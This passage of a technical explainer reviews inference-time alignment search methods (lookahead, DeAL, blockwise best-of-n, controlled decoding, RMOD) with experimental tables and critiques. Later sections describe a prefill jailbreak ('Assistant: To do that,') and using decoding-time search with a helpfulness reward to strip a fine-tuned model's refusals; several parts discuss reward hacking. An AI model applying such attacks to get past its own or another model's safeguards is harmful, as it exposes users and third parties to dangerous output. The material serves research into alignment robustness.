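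| The cost is at most w times the optimum (A* with h multiplied by w) | An h that was admissible before the multiplication | λ multiplies an estimate that was never admissible |
| The result matches ordinary beam search | No heuristic, and a score that only falls | The heuristic changes which prefixes stay |

Losing the optimum may matter less than the table suggests. Meister and colleagues note that beam search often produces better translations than exact search for the most probable text. When they added a heuristic to correct for length, the search frequently missed the result beam search would have found with the same scoring function, yet BLEU improved. For alignment, the highest-scoring text may also be a product of reward hacking. Losing the ability to backtrack matters more in practice, because a decoder that has discarded a good prefix can't recover it when the lookahead turns out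 to be wrong.

### How far to look ahead

Lookahead helps only if it is long enough to show differences in how well candidates meet the objective. Otherwise, the heuristic h is the same for every candidate, and the search ranks them by log-probability alone. For example, if a summary must fit in ten words, looking two tokens ahead shows almost nothing about its final length.

A long lookahead, by contrast, may follow a continuation that the model would rarely write. If each token in a greedy continuation has probability 0.8, the model would produce the same continuation 33% of the time over 5 tokens, but only 0.08% of the time over 32. This does no harm if other continuations would earn similar rewards, but if they wouldn't, one long continuation is a poor sample of what may follow.

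Looking further ahead doesn't always lead to a better choice, even when the lookahead checks every possible continuation. Suppose a four-token text can start with X or Y, each with probability 0.5. After X, the most likely second token has probability 0.9, the third is one of two equally likely tokens, and the fourth is certain. After Y, the most likely second token has probability 0.8, the third is certain, and the fourth is one of four equally likely tokens. The most probable sequence starts with X at two tokens, Y at three, and X again at four, so looking two tokens past the first leads to a worse choice than looking one past it.

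| Tokens covered | Most probable text after X | Most probable text after Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | X |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.40 | Y |
| 4 (the whole text) | 0.225 | 0.10 | X |

Looking at three tokens can give the wrong answer even when looking at two gives the right one. Trauger and Tewari tested exhaustive lookahead on small random Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. It found the most probable sequence every time only when the lookahead was as long as the whole sequence.

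There are few measurements on real text. On the keyword task, Lu and colleagues found that lengthening greedy lookahead improved results up to about 5 to 7 tokens, then made them worse. That range reflects the task's short sentences and handful of keywords. For translation they chose 35 tokens, probably because a required term can belong near the end of a long sentence.

*AdaDec* (2025) reports a similar peak for code. Its decoder looks ahead only when the model is uncertain about the next token, which happened at about 7% of tokens on average. It then continues each of the top three candidates greedily and picks the one with the highest average log-probability, without a separate objective. A 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 62.20% of 164 Python problems with greedy decoding, 62.80% with a lookahead of 2 tokens, 65.24% with 5, and between 63.41% and 64.63% with 6 to 9. The peak is 107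 problems solved, compared with 104 to 106 for the longer lookaheads, so the evidence that 5 is better than 9 is weak.

Average accuracy can also hide where lookahead helps. *LEAD* (2026) tested an eight-move lookahead on a checkers-jumping puzzle, with 50 sampled solutions for each move. The lookahead slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy moves but raised accuracy on the hardest moves for both o4-mini and GPT-5.2. Because one bad move ruins the whole solution, the gain on hard moves can outweigh the loss on easy ones.

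Sampling several continuations per candidate gives a steadier estimate than sampling one. *Sampling for Quality* (2026), which applies lookahead within a particle method (one that runs many responses in parallel and copies the promising ones), samples two by default. *Efficient and Trainable Language Model Test-Time Scaling via Local Branch Routing* (2026) instead samples a small tree before each commitment, in which every prefix branches into K tokens down to a depth of L. With K = 3 and L = 4, building the tree takes 120 tokens, compared with 4 for a single continuation of the same depth. The tree contains 81 different continuations, but each is only four tokens long.

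A developer can choose the lookahead length with the same test that checks a prefix score. The developer extends each saved prefix by 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens and repeats the test on the extended texts. The extensions must be newly generated. If they reuse the next tokens of the saved response, tau will rise with length simply because the scored text contains more of the answer.

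## DeAL: lookahead search for keywords, length, helpfulness and harmlessness

DeAL applies greedy lookahead to any objective that a program can score. Huang and colleagues tested it on two objectives that ordinary code can check, required keywords and a length limit, and on two that need a learned reward model, helpfulness and harmlessness. They also treat the prompt as one of the search's settings. The prompt consists of a task instruction ("summarise this article"), an optional alignment instruction ("in no more than ten words") and the input. A developer might leave out the alignment instruction and rely on search alone because the objective is confidential or hard to put into words. In the summarisation experiment, omitting the instruction made the summaries less accurate.

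### One step of the search

For each token of the response, the program does the following:

1. It gets the next-token probabilities from the base model and keeps the k most likely tokens as candidates.
2. It extends each candidate by up to l more tokens, always taking the most likely one.
3. It scores each extended text against the objective. This score is h.
4. It computes c = log P(prefix) + λ · h(prefix plus lookahead), where the prefix now includes the candidate token.
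5. It appends the candidate with the highest c to the response, discards the lookahead text and starts again.

The framework also allows a sampled or beam-search lookahead, but every experiment used this greedy version.

In an example with invented numbers, a user writes, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. How do I make it stop?" The program tries three possible first tokens for its reply, and a harmlessness model scores each result from 0 to 1.

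| Token | Probability | Greedy lookahead | h | c, λ = 1 | c, λ = 2 | c, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | 0.60 | "could put sleeping pills in its food" | 0.1 | **−0.41** | −0.31 | 1.49 |
| "Try" | 0.25 | "earplugs or a white-noise machine" | 0.8 | −0.59 | **0.21** | 14.61 |
| "Talk" | 0.05 | "to your neighbour about it first" | 0.9 | −2.10 | −1.20 | **15.00** |

With λ at 1, the program picks "You", which leads to the sleeping pills. With λ at 2, it picks "Try". With λ at 20, it picks "Talk" because h is 0.1 higher, even though the base model would rarely write that word. A difference that small could easily be noise in the reward model. A λ that suits one reward model may also be far too large for another. Huang and colleagues give no value for λ in the 2024 version of the paper, which makes the experiments harder to reproduce.

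Discarding the lookahead text loses little. After the program chooses "Try", the base model's most likely next token is still "earplugs", so the same continuation is again among the candidates in the next step.

IBM's toolkit for steering language models includes a version of DeAL with very different defaults: a lookahead of 4 tokens, 8 beams of which the program keeps 4, and at most 10 rounds. A user enforcing a length limit would need a longer lookahead.

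### Sentences from keywords

CommonGen is a dataset of keyword sets, and the task is to write one sensible sentence containing all three to five words in a set. Huang and colleagues used k = 10 and l = 32, and put the keywords in the prompt for both the search and the baseline. With search, coverage (the share of sentences containing every keyword) rose from 0.62 to 0.80 for Falcon-7B-instruct, from 0.71 to 0.85 for MPT-7B-instruct and from 0.30 to 0.51 for Dolly-v2-3B. Different forms of a word counted, so "looks" satisfied "look". Coverage fell as the number of keywords grew, with or without search. Huang and colleagues saw no grammatical problems in the sentences, so they measured only coverage and did not test whether search made the sentences clumsier.

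In this experiment, h was 1 if the text contained every keyword and 0 otherwise. As long as no candidate's lookahead contains every keyword, h is 0 for all of them and the program picks the most likely token, just as greedy decoding would. When a less likely candidate's lookahead does contain every keyword, and λ is large enough, the program picks that candidate. From then on, the most likely token always leads to the same continuation, so the program follows it to the end. The finished sentence is therefore what greedy decoding would have written if one token had been changed and it had continued from there. If a keyword set needs two unusual choices, h is still 0 for the first, so the search doesn't favor it.

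One published example doesn't fit this account. For "field", "look" and "stand", Dolly generated "The field is beautiful today" without search and "A field full of flowers looks beautiful" with it. Neither sentence contains all three words, so an all-or-nothing score should have left the greedy sentence unchanged. Perhaps the code gave partial credit, or the baseline used a different decoding method. Partial credit seems the better design because it lets the search add keywords one at a time.

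### Summaries of ten words or fewer

The length experiment used news articles from XSUM, a summarisation dataset. Huang and colleagues kept only the 176 test articles whose human-written summary had ten words or fewer, so that the limit was always achievable. They used k = 5 and l = 32, and h recorded whether the summary met the limit. One person rated each summary for faithfulness (whether the article supports everything in it) and, on a five-point scale, for relevance and coherence.

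| Model and method | Within ten words | Faithful | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, instruction only | 0.16 | 0.79 | 4.21 | 4.72 |
| Falcon, search only | 0.44 | 0.48 | 4.15 | 4.45 |
| Falcon, both | 0.73 | 0.72 | 4.04 | 4.66 |
| MPT, instruction only | 0.03 | 0.86 | 4.66 | 4.93 |
| MPT, search only | 0.53 | 0.79 | 4.34 | 4.83 |
| MPT, both | 0.53 | 0.86 | 4.31 | 4.97 |

Search improved compliance far more than the instruction did, but for Falcon, search without the instruction made many summaries false. For an article about the poet Rob Donn, who was born in 1714, search alone produced "1714-died poet's work to be recreated in Strathnaver." Search with the instruction produced "Wall hanging to celebrate Rob Donn's life and work."

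The reason is that search can choose only among the continuations the base model proposes. Huang and colleagues found that these models tend to write long summaries unless the prompt asks for short ones, so the five most likely tokens rarely lead to a summary that is both short and good. The score doesn't correct for this, because the length check accepts any text that ends in time, even if it is false, and the log-probability term covers only the text up to the candidate token. The search therefore selects odd openings that lead to an early ending. Including the length instruction in the prompt changes the model's probabilities, so the five candidates lead to short, accurate summaries more often. Developers should therefore state the objective in the prompt when they can, even if a search will enforce it.

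Later work on length control relies more on the prompt and on complete drafts. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) adjusts length targets, filters sampled summaries and automates revision. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) explains in the prompt what its feedback means, then interrupts the model at sentence boundaries to insert that feedback. Neither method needs fine-tuning.

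### Helpfulness and harmlessness

No simple program can check whether a response is harmless, so Huang and colleagues trained three reward models on HH-RLHF: one on its harmlessness data, one on its helpfulness data and one on both. Each was a fine-tuned OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as the base model, MPT-7B-instruct. People judged the final responses, so reward hacking can't have inflated the results.

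The baselines were a safety prompt ("You are a friendly and responsible assistant", plus further instructions) and reranking, in which beam search generates several complete responses and a reward model selects one. The test prompts came from HH-RLHF and from HarmfulQ, which contains only malicious questions. The table gives the share of responses that raters judged harmless or helpful.

| Method | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
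|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Safety prompt | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Reranking for harmlessness | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Reranking for helpfulness | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DeAL, harmlessness only | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| DeAL, 0.75 harmless + 0.25 helpful | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| DeAL, 0.50 harmless + 0.50 helpful | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| DeAL, 0.25 harmless + 0.50 helpful | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
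| DeAL, helpfulness only | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| DeAL, one reward model for both | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

(The weights 0.25 and 0.50 are probably a misprint for 0.25 and 0.75, since the others add up to 1.)

Reranking for harmlessness did not improve the responses to malicious questions. Huang and colleagues argue that good candidates are harder to find once the responses are complete, whereas DeAL can abandon a bad response in its first few words. Beam search also tends to return very similar responses, which leaves few distinct candidates to rerank. Reranking independent samples would have been a stronger baseline.

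Using DeAL to search for harmlessness alone made the model less helpful than with no search, and searching for helpfulness alone more than halved its harmlessness on malicious questions. Weighting the two objectives gives a developer some control over this trade-off, but the right weights vary with the prompt. When the user asked how to buy stolen goods, a harmlessness weight of 0.5 was enough to produce "It is illegal to buy stolen goods." When the user asked about the benefits of joining a neo-Nazi organisation, the model listed some at 0.5 and declined only at 0.75.

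The reward model trained on both kinds of data did better than any of the mixtures on HH-RLHF harmlessness, and no mixture came close to it on harmlessness and helpfulness together. A likely reason is that a weighted sum applies the same trade-off to every prompt, while a model trained on both can learn which prompts call for a refusal. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence, because the two models may score on different scales. Huang and colleagues suggest trained weights or a piecewise rule instead, but test neither. A piecewise rule could, for instance, ignore helpfulness whenever the harmlessness score is low.

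A response can be harmless but still bad. In one HH-RLHF prompt, the user asked whether some people enjoy a particular sexual practice. The base model correctly answered yes, but with DeAL and a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, it answered "I don't think so." Short denials like this are an easy way to score well on a harmlessness reward model.

### Search, RLHF and a simple jailbreak

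Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes the language model itself to earn a higher reward. Huang and colleagues compared it with search, using the smaller Dolly-v2-3B as the base model. Each method used the reward model trained on both objectives.

| Method | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| RLHF | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| DeAL | 0.83 | 0.53 |
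| RLHF and DeAL | 0.93 | 0.70 |

RLHF was the better single method here. It matched DeAL on harmlessness, was more helpful, and needs no extra computation after training. The argument for DeAL is that it can handle objectives the developer doesn't know at training time and can be used as a second layer. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Huang and colleagues call it "largely complementary" to existing methods. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* also adds a decoding step to preference training. It needs no training beyond direct preference optimisation (a common way to fine-tune on preference data without a separate reward model), and it outperformed strong baselines at several model sizes.

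Huang and colleagues also tried a basic jailbreak on MPT, adding "Assistant: To do that," after each HarmfulQ question so that the model would continue as if it had already agreed to help. Only 17% of the base model's responses were harmless, and the safety prompt raised this to 20%. DeAL with the harmlessness reward reached 73%.

That figure depends on a lenient standard. Almost every response still read as a continuation of the harmful opening, and with five candidates per step the search found no completely harmless continuation. Huang and colleagues therefore asked raters to count a response as harmful only if it contained directly harmful information that someone could use. Asked how to steal someone's identity, for example, the model recommended going to a bank and asking for the manager. The raters applied the same standard to all three methods, so the comparison between them is fair,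 but the 73% can't be compared with the 100% that DeAL scored on the unaltered questions. Huang and colleagues describe the attack as weak and the test as preliminary.

### How much weight the results can bear

Huang and colleagues don't state how many prompts the raters judged for harmlessness and helpfulness. There were probably 30 in each set, because every score in the comparisons with prompting, reranking and RLHF is a multiple of 1/30, rounded to two decimal places. With 30 prompts, DeAL's 1.00 on HarmfulQ means 30 harmless responses, compared with 19 for the safety prompt. That gap is too wide to put down to chance, but most of the others could be chance. DeAL's 0.67 for helpfulness is two responses better than the safety prompt's 0.60, and a score of 0.67 on 30 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.81. Adding DeAL to RLHF made four more responses harmless.

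The summary ratings have the same problem. Of the 18 averages, 16 are consistent with a sample of 29 summaries. If that was the sample size, the number of faithful summaries from Falcon fell from 23 to 14, which is probably a real drop. Huang and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in quality between the instruction alone and the instruction with search, but a test on 29 summaries could easily miss a fall in faithfulness from 0.79 to 0.60.

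The ratings are also uncertain. Only one person rated each summary, so we can't tell how closely two people would have agreed. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, rated the same summaries, but its agreement with the human raters was only 0.127 for Falcon and 0.115 for MPT, on a scale where 1 usually means perfect agreement. It rated nearly all of them factual, so Huang and colleagues reasonably reported only the human ratings.

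In *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024) used much larger samples of 1,000 CommonGen keyword sets and 2,000 HH-RLHF conversations. They used the same kind of lookahead, but picked the token with the highest reward regardless of its log-probability. Their keyword score gives partial credit. They judged harmlessness with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that they found to be 94% reliable at recognising harmless responses.

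| Base model | Harmless: greedy | Harmless: beam search | Harmless: lookahead | All keywords: greedy | All keywords: lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 80.30% | 68.80% | 91.75% | 60.80% | 93.10% |
| Bloomz-7.1B | 72.10% | 78.80% | 87.60% | 88.30% | 96.40% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 91.75% | 91.75% | 97.15% | 85.70% | 96.20% |

The samples are large enough to leave little doubt that lookahead makes small models follow such objectives more closely. It raised harmlessness by 5 to 16 percentage points over greedy decoding and also beat ordinary five-beam search on all three models. But the experiment did not measure helpfulness, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from evasive answers.

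Nakshatri and colleagues also tested having a smaller model write the lookahead, which Huang and colleagues had only proposed. When OPT-125M wrote it for OPT-13B, harmlessness was 89.65%, close to the full method's 91.75%, but complete keyword coverage fell from 93.1% to 81.7%. A small model can probably predict whether a reply will become harmful more easily than it can predict the exact words a larger model will use. In a faster variant, the small model drafts several tokens, and the program accepts those the large model would also have written if their reward is high enough. When the draft fails either check, the program eventually falls back on searching token by token. With OPT-125M as the drafter, 87.85% of responses were harmless.

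The most serious gap in the evidence is that neither group compared lookahead with best-of-n at equal compute. A rough calculation suggests that best-of-n would be hard to beat on the objectives that code can check. Suppose each draw succeeds independently, at the same rate as the response to the instruction alone. At least one of two draws would then contain every keyword 86% of the time for Falcon, 92% for MPT and 51% for Dolly, compared with 80%, 85% and 51% for DeAL. With eight draws, Falcon would produce at least one summary within ten words 75% of the time, compared with 73% for DeAL. Eight 40-token summaries total 320 tokens, as many as DeAL generates in lookahead to choose its first two tokens.

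The calculation overestimates best-of-n, because some keyword sets and articles are so hard that every sample fails, and random sampling can do worse than greedy decoding. In Nakshatri and colleagues' tests, random sampling at one common setting cut OPT-13B's complete keyword coverage from 60.8% to 37.1%. Still, best-of-n uses so much less compute that a developer should try it before building a lookahead search.

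Huang and colleagues also used 2023 models that followed instructions poorly. MPT, for example, met a ten-word limit 3% of the time when asked. Search has much less to fix when a model usually follows the prompt, as Qwen1.5's harmlessness results suggest. The size of DeAL's gains is therefore a poor guide to the gains to expect with current models, although the search depends on what the base model proposes with any model.

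### Steering a model away from its training

Whoever chooses the reward function can choose a harmful one. Huang and colleagues applied the search to the Dolly model they had aligned with RLHF, using the helpfulness reward alone, and got past its refusals or denials on all four prompts they tried. For example, the model had declined to help when asked how to get revenge on someone, but with the search it suggested ways to make the person suffer. They conclude that values added by fine-tuning are only "a cloak of alignment" that someone who controls decoding can remove.

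Four prompts and a 3-billion-parameter model are weak evidence for such a general claim, and some of the answers were useless, such as instructions for a home-made weapon that began with getting a sharp knife. The attack also requires access to the model's token probabilities and control over which token comes next. Huang and colleagues noted that no provider offered such complete access at the time, although some let users raise or lower the probability of particular tokens. Anyone running a model from downloaded weights has full access. A model that gives harmful openings very low probabilities would resist a search over five candidates, but an attacker can use more computation to consider more candidates and look further ahead.

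## Blockwise best-of-n, step by step

DeAL discards the lookahead text that it generates to score its candidates. Blockwise best-of-n needs far less text for each token it keeps, because the text it scores can become part of the response. Mudgal and colleagues introduced it as part of controlled decoding, their method for steering a frozen base model with a learned prefix score. The program repeats four steps:

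1. It samples n continuations of the current prefix from the base model. Each is M tokens long, or shorter if it reaches the end-of-sequence token.
2. It scores the prefix together with each continuation.
3. It appends the continuation with the highest score and discards the others.
4. It stops if the chosen block contains the end-of-sequence token, and otherwise returns to step 1.

With n = 6, the program generates about six tokens for every token in the response. The base model's probabilities affect which blocks the program samples but not which one it picks, so unlike DeAL, it has no λ to tune. A developer can steer harder by raising n or by choosing more often. The number of candidates can also differ between blocks, as in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*.

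Some candidates may finish while others are still incomplete. A value function can compare them directly, because the value of a finished response is its reward. But an ordinary reward model tends to favour longer prefixes, so the program might keep rejecting the candidates that stop and produce needlessly long responses.

### From one token to a whole response

If M is at least the length of the longest response, the program chooses only once. The method is then ordinary best-of-n, provided that the prefix scorer agrees with the reward model on finished responses. A learned scorer agrees with it only approximately.

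At the other end, M = 1, the program samples n single tokens and keeps the one with the highest score. This is close to token-by-token guidance, except that guidance reweights the whole vocabulary and then samples. With M = 1 the candidates are often identical, which is less likely with longer blocks. For example, if the base model gives one token a probability of 0.95, all six of six draws produce that token 74% of the time.

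Choosing block by block also lets the program show text to the user early, which could make the wait for an essay much shorter. Best-of-n has to finish and score all n responses before it shows anything, because any of them might score highest. The blockwise program never revises a chosen block, so it can send the first M tokens while it works on the next block.

Blockwise best-of-n can show its first words sooner than ordinary best-of-n, but it may take longer to complete the response. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, timed both methods with 16 candidates on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Controlled decoding with 16-token blocks took 3.14 seconds per 100 tokens, and best-of-16 took 1.0. At those speeds, the blockwise method would show the first words of a 256-token response after about 0.5 seconds and the last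 words after 8.0, while best-of-16 would show the whole response after 2.6. Both methods generate the same number of tokens, so the extra time probably comes from stopping to score the candidates every 16 tokens, and longer blocks would reduce it.

### How far the search moves from the base model

For a response of L tokens, the KL divergence between the search's outputs and the base model's is at most

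(log n − (n−1)/n) · ⌈L/M⌉,

where ⌈L/M⌉ is the number of blocks, rounded up. The program runs best-of-n once per block, so each block adds at most the best-of-n bound. The contributions add up because the probability of a response is a product over its blocks, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Beirami and colleagues prove the bound for any prefix score, good or bad. When responses vary in length, the formula uses the average number of blocks in the responses that the search produces. A search that makes responses longer therefore raises its own bound.

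For L = 128 and M = 32, there are four blocks. With n = 6, each block adds at most 1.792 − 0.833 = 0.958, so the total is at most 3.83.

| Method, for a 128-token response | Tokens generated | Bound on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-6 | 768 | 0.96 |
| Blockwise best-of-6, 32-token blocks | 768 | 3.83 |
| Best-of-50 | 6,400 | 2.93 |
| Best-of-125 | 16,000 | 3.84 |

For the same amount of generated text, the blockwise search can move up to four times as far from the base model as best-of-6. Ordinary best-of-n needs about 125 samples to reach the same bound. The extra distance is an advantage if the score is accurate, but it raises the risk of reward hacking if the score is not.

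As with best-of-n, the bound is loose when candidates are identical. If all six candidate blocks are the same, choosing among them changes nothing, but the formula still adds 0.958. Short blocks are more likely to be identical than complete responses, so the bound probably overstates the divergence more for blockwise search than for best-of-n. Mudgal and colleagues plot both kinds of search at their upper bounds, which makes them look slightly worse than they are when compared with models whose divergence was estimated directly.

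### Results on PaLM 2 models

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest model in a family that Google released in 2023, and fine-tuned the prefix scorer from the same model. They mostly compared methods at equal KL divergence, a measure of distance from the base model, to see which earned the most reward or won the most comparisons.

The first experiment gave longer replies to Reddit conversations a higher reward. A program can measure length exactly, so reward hacking can't distort the result. Blockwise search with n = 6 produced about the same length and the same KL bound as best-of-50. The two bounds agree if the responses averaged about three blocks, since 3 × 0.958 = 2.87. Blockwise search also had a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO).

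Blockwise search did less well on objectives that need a learned reward model. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a larger PaLM 2 model judged each response against one from the base model. Blockwise search improved the win rate substantially, but best-of-n had the best trade-off. Token-by-token guidance barely helped. On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise search beat IPO, a relative of DPO, but again fell short of best-of-n.

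One likely reason is that the two searches used different scorers. Best-of-n used the reward model itself, which matched human preferences on 70.9% of 1,500 test pairs. The prefix scorer matched them on only 63.1%, even though the pairs were complete responses, which should be the easiest texts for it to score. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of choosing in blocks from the effect of using a worse scorer.

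Methods matched on divergence can also use different amounts of compute. If a response has two blocks, blockwise best-of-8 has a divergence bound of 2.41, which ordinary best-of-n reaches at n = 29. So best-of-n won the comparison with more than three times as many samples. On this evidence, a developer who mainly wants to stay close to the base model should prefer best-of-n, but one with limited compute needs a comparison at equal n.

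Mudgal and colleagues ran two comparisons of that kind, and the results differ by objective:

- On length, blockwise search on the original base model beat best-of-n on a DPO-trained model for n = 4, 8 and 16, and its lead grew with n.
- On helpfulness and harmlessness, they applied both searches to a DPO-trained model with n = 4, and neither did better than the other.

They conclude from the length result that blockwise search is "strictly better than DPO" at a fixed throughput. That claim is too strong because the result covers only one objective, with an exact reward.

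The prefix scorer also worked on models it wasn't trained for, although a value function is strictly valid for only one base model. When Mudgal and colleagues moved the scorer to larger PaLM 2 models without retraining it, blockwise search performed about as well as best-of-n, both on length and on helpfulness and harmlessness. Oddly, the scorer had fallen short of best-of-n on the model it was trained for, and they don't explain the difference. The models all came from one family, so the result may not hold between models from different developers.

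Combining the search with DPO reduced the number of candidates needed. At a total divergence of about 5, DPO with blockwise best-of-8 matched or slightly outperformed blockwise best-of-32 alone. About half of the combined method's divergence came from DPO and half from the search. Adding the two figures only approximates the total, because the exact calculation averages DPO's contribution over the responses that the search selects, and the search may well favour the responses whose probability DPO raised most.

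These figures also imply that the typical response was no longer than about 64 tokens. A bound of about 5 with n = 32 implies two blocks per response, and Mudgal and colleagues tried no blocks longer than 32 tokens for this objective. (Within that range, shorter blocks generally gave worse trade-offs.) The experiments therefore provide little evidence about long answers, where the search makes many more choices and its bound is much higher.

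### Why a noisy scorer failed on length

Mudgal and colleagues trained two prefix scorers, and on the length task only one of them worked well with blocks. The scorers differ in the target that training sets for each prefix:

- CD-FUDGE, based on an earlier method called FUDGE, samples a complete response and uses its final reward as the target for every prefix in it.
- CD-Q uses the average of the scorer's own estimates for every possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Only a finished response has its actual reward as the target.

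Suppose a reply begins "Thanks for" and could end after 10 tokens or after 200. Each CD-FUDGE training example contains one of these outcomes, sampled at random. The outcomes average out over enough examples, and Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, this training converges on the value function. With limited data, the estimates remain noisy. CD-Q computes its targets from an average over next tokens, so they vary less.

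Mudgal and colleagues used both scorers to predict the length of finished responses and found that CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier. They suspect this is why it did poorly with blocks.

A simple model shows how much noisy scores can reduce the reward. Suppose the true values of six candidate blocks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect scorer picks a block that is, on average, 1.27 above the mean. If the scorer adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, its pick is only 0.57 above the mean, because the winner is often a mediocre block whose score was raised by a large error. If the scorer always makes the same error on the same text, the search still moves just as far from the base model, so in every block it gains less than half the reward for the same divergence.

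This doesn't fully explain the result, because CD-FUDGE worked well on length when it guided the model token by token. Perhaps its errors mattered less there. Candidates that differ by one token share almost all their text, whereas those that differ by a whole block share less. The scorer therefore probably makes similar errors on all the one-token candidates, which doesn't affect their ranking. Mudgal and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the two scorers were almost equally accurate (62.9% and 63.1%) and both improved substantially on the base model when used blockwise.

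Always taking the top-scoring candidate is most fragile when the scores are close. In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) point out that an error slightly larger than half the gap between the best two scores is enough to reverse their order. Their system compares candidates in pairs, gives less weight to uncertain scores and samples from the resulting ratings. They prove that small errors then change the selection probabilities only slightly. Much of that stability comes from the sampling, so a developer could get some of it without the pairwise comparisons.

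A scorer can also fail completely. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), controlled decoding did not meaningfully improve on Llama3-8B-Instruct without it. Changing the reward model, the steering strength, the scorer's architecture or the size of the training set made no difference. The paper attributes the failure to a value function that gave no meaningful estimate of the final reward, although the same architecture had worked in tests where Qwen-3-8B generated the training responses.

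### Weighting several objectives block by block

Like DeAL, controlled decoding can combine objectives in a weighted sum, though the developer still has to choose the weights. When Mudgal and colleagues scored candidates only on helpfulness and harmlessness, the responses also became longer. Adding a length penalty kept the length unchanged but lowered the win rate.

Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), the method that Son and colleagues propose, instead computes new weights for every block. It aims to improve whichever objective is doing worst. For each block, the program does the following:

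1. It samples n candidate blocks and scores each one with a separate value function for every objective.
2. It starts with equal weights and adjusts them step by step to minimise the average of exp(λ · weighted sum of values) over the candidates. This moves weight towards objectives with low values.
3. It picks the candidate with the highest weighted sum under the final weights.

In an example with invented values, a user asks how many painkillers to take for a bad headache.

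| Candidate block | Helpful | Harmless | Equal weights | RMOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take three or four at once and" | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.55** | 0.2 |
| "Follow the dose on the packet, and" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | **0.4** |
| "Most painkillers will do, so just" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.3 |

Every candidate has a lower value for harmlessness than for helpfulness, so RMOD gives harmlessness all the weight and picks the second block. If helpfulness were lower for every candidate for the next block, the weight would move to helpfulness. In less clear-cut cases, several objectives share the weight. Son and colleagues show that, in the exact solution, all objectives with nonzero weight have the same expected value, and any objective with a higher expected value gets no weight. A large λ concentrates the weight on one objective, while a small λ keeps the weights nearly equal.

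The published formula for step 2 wrongly counts likely blocks twice. It multiplies each candidate's term by the base model's probability of that block, but the program has already sampled the candidates according to those probabilities. The probabilities of 16-token blocks can differ by orders of magnitude, so a single candidate could largely determine the weights.

RMOD also needs values on comparable scales, or the objective with the lowest scale will always look the worst. Scale matters with fixed weights too, because Karmakar and colleagues prove that an objective's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores. They therefore rescale each objective to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one within every set of candidates. This rescaling wouldn't work for RMOD, because it would give every objective the same average and hide which one is behind.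 On one of their datasets, Son and colleagues rescale with a fixed mean and standard deviation from the training data, which keeps that information.

The main RMOD tests used the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with 1,024 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness and responses of up to 256 tokens. RMOD with 16-token blocks and n = 4 achieved a higher worst-case reward (the reward on the lowest-scoring objective) than best-of-16. The token counts below are for a full-length response.

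| RMOD setting | n | Tokens generated | Bound on KL divergence | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-token blocks | 2 | 512 | 2.87 | 0.68 |
| 16-token blocks | 4 | 1,024 | 9.43 | 0.95 |
| Whole response | 4 | 1,024 | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| Whole response | 16 | 4,096 | 3.02 | 0.80 |

The blockwise search got a higher reward with a quarter of the generated text, but its KL bound was three times as high. At a KL bound of about 3, choosing among 16 whole responses scored 0.80, while choosing between two candidate blocks at each step scored 0.68. This matches the PaLM 2 results on helpfulness and harmlessness, where blockwise selection gave more reward per generated token than whole-response selection but less per unit of KL divergence.

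Blocks account for much of the gain over best-of-16. With 16-token blocks, n = 4 and equal weights, the worst-case reward was 0.82, slightly above the 0.80 for RMOD choosing among 16 whole responses. RMOD's weights raised it to 0.95. They added less than 5% to the generation time, because finding a few weights takes little computation compared with running the language model. RMOD also beat equal weights in a test with up to ten objectives, such as autonomy and compassion, although both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew.

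RMOD's advantage over best-of-n nearly disappeared when GPT-4o, rather than the reward models, judged the responses. GPT-4o scored each response separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Son and colleagues compared the lower of the two scores with the base model's. RMOD with 16-token blocks and n = 16 won 59.1% of these comparisons. Best-of-16 won 58.5% when it selected for helpfulness alone, and the 0.6-point gap on 1,024 prompts could easily be chance. When it selected for harmlessness alone, best-of-16 won only 51.1%, slightly less than with two candidates, a drop that Son and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

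A developer whose objectives rarely change may not need to run a search for every response. Son and colleagues fine-tuned the Gemma model on RMOD's responses to 16,000 prompts. Without any search, the fine-tuned model won 57.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and took about a tenth as long to generate each response.

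## Choosing the block length

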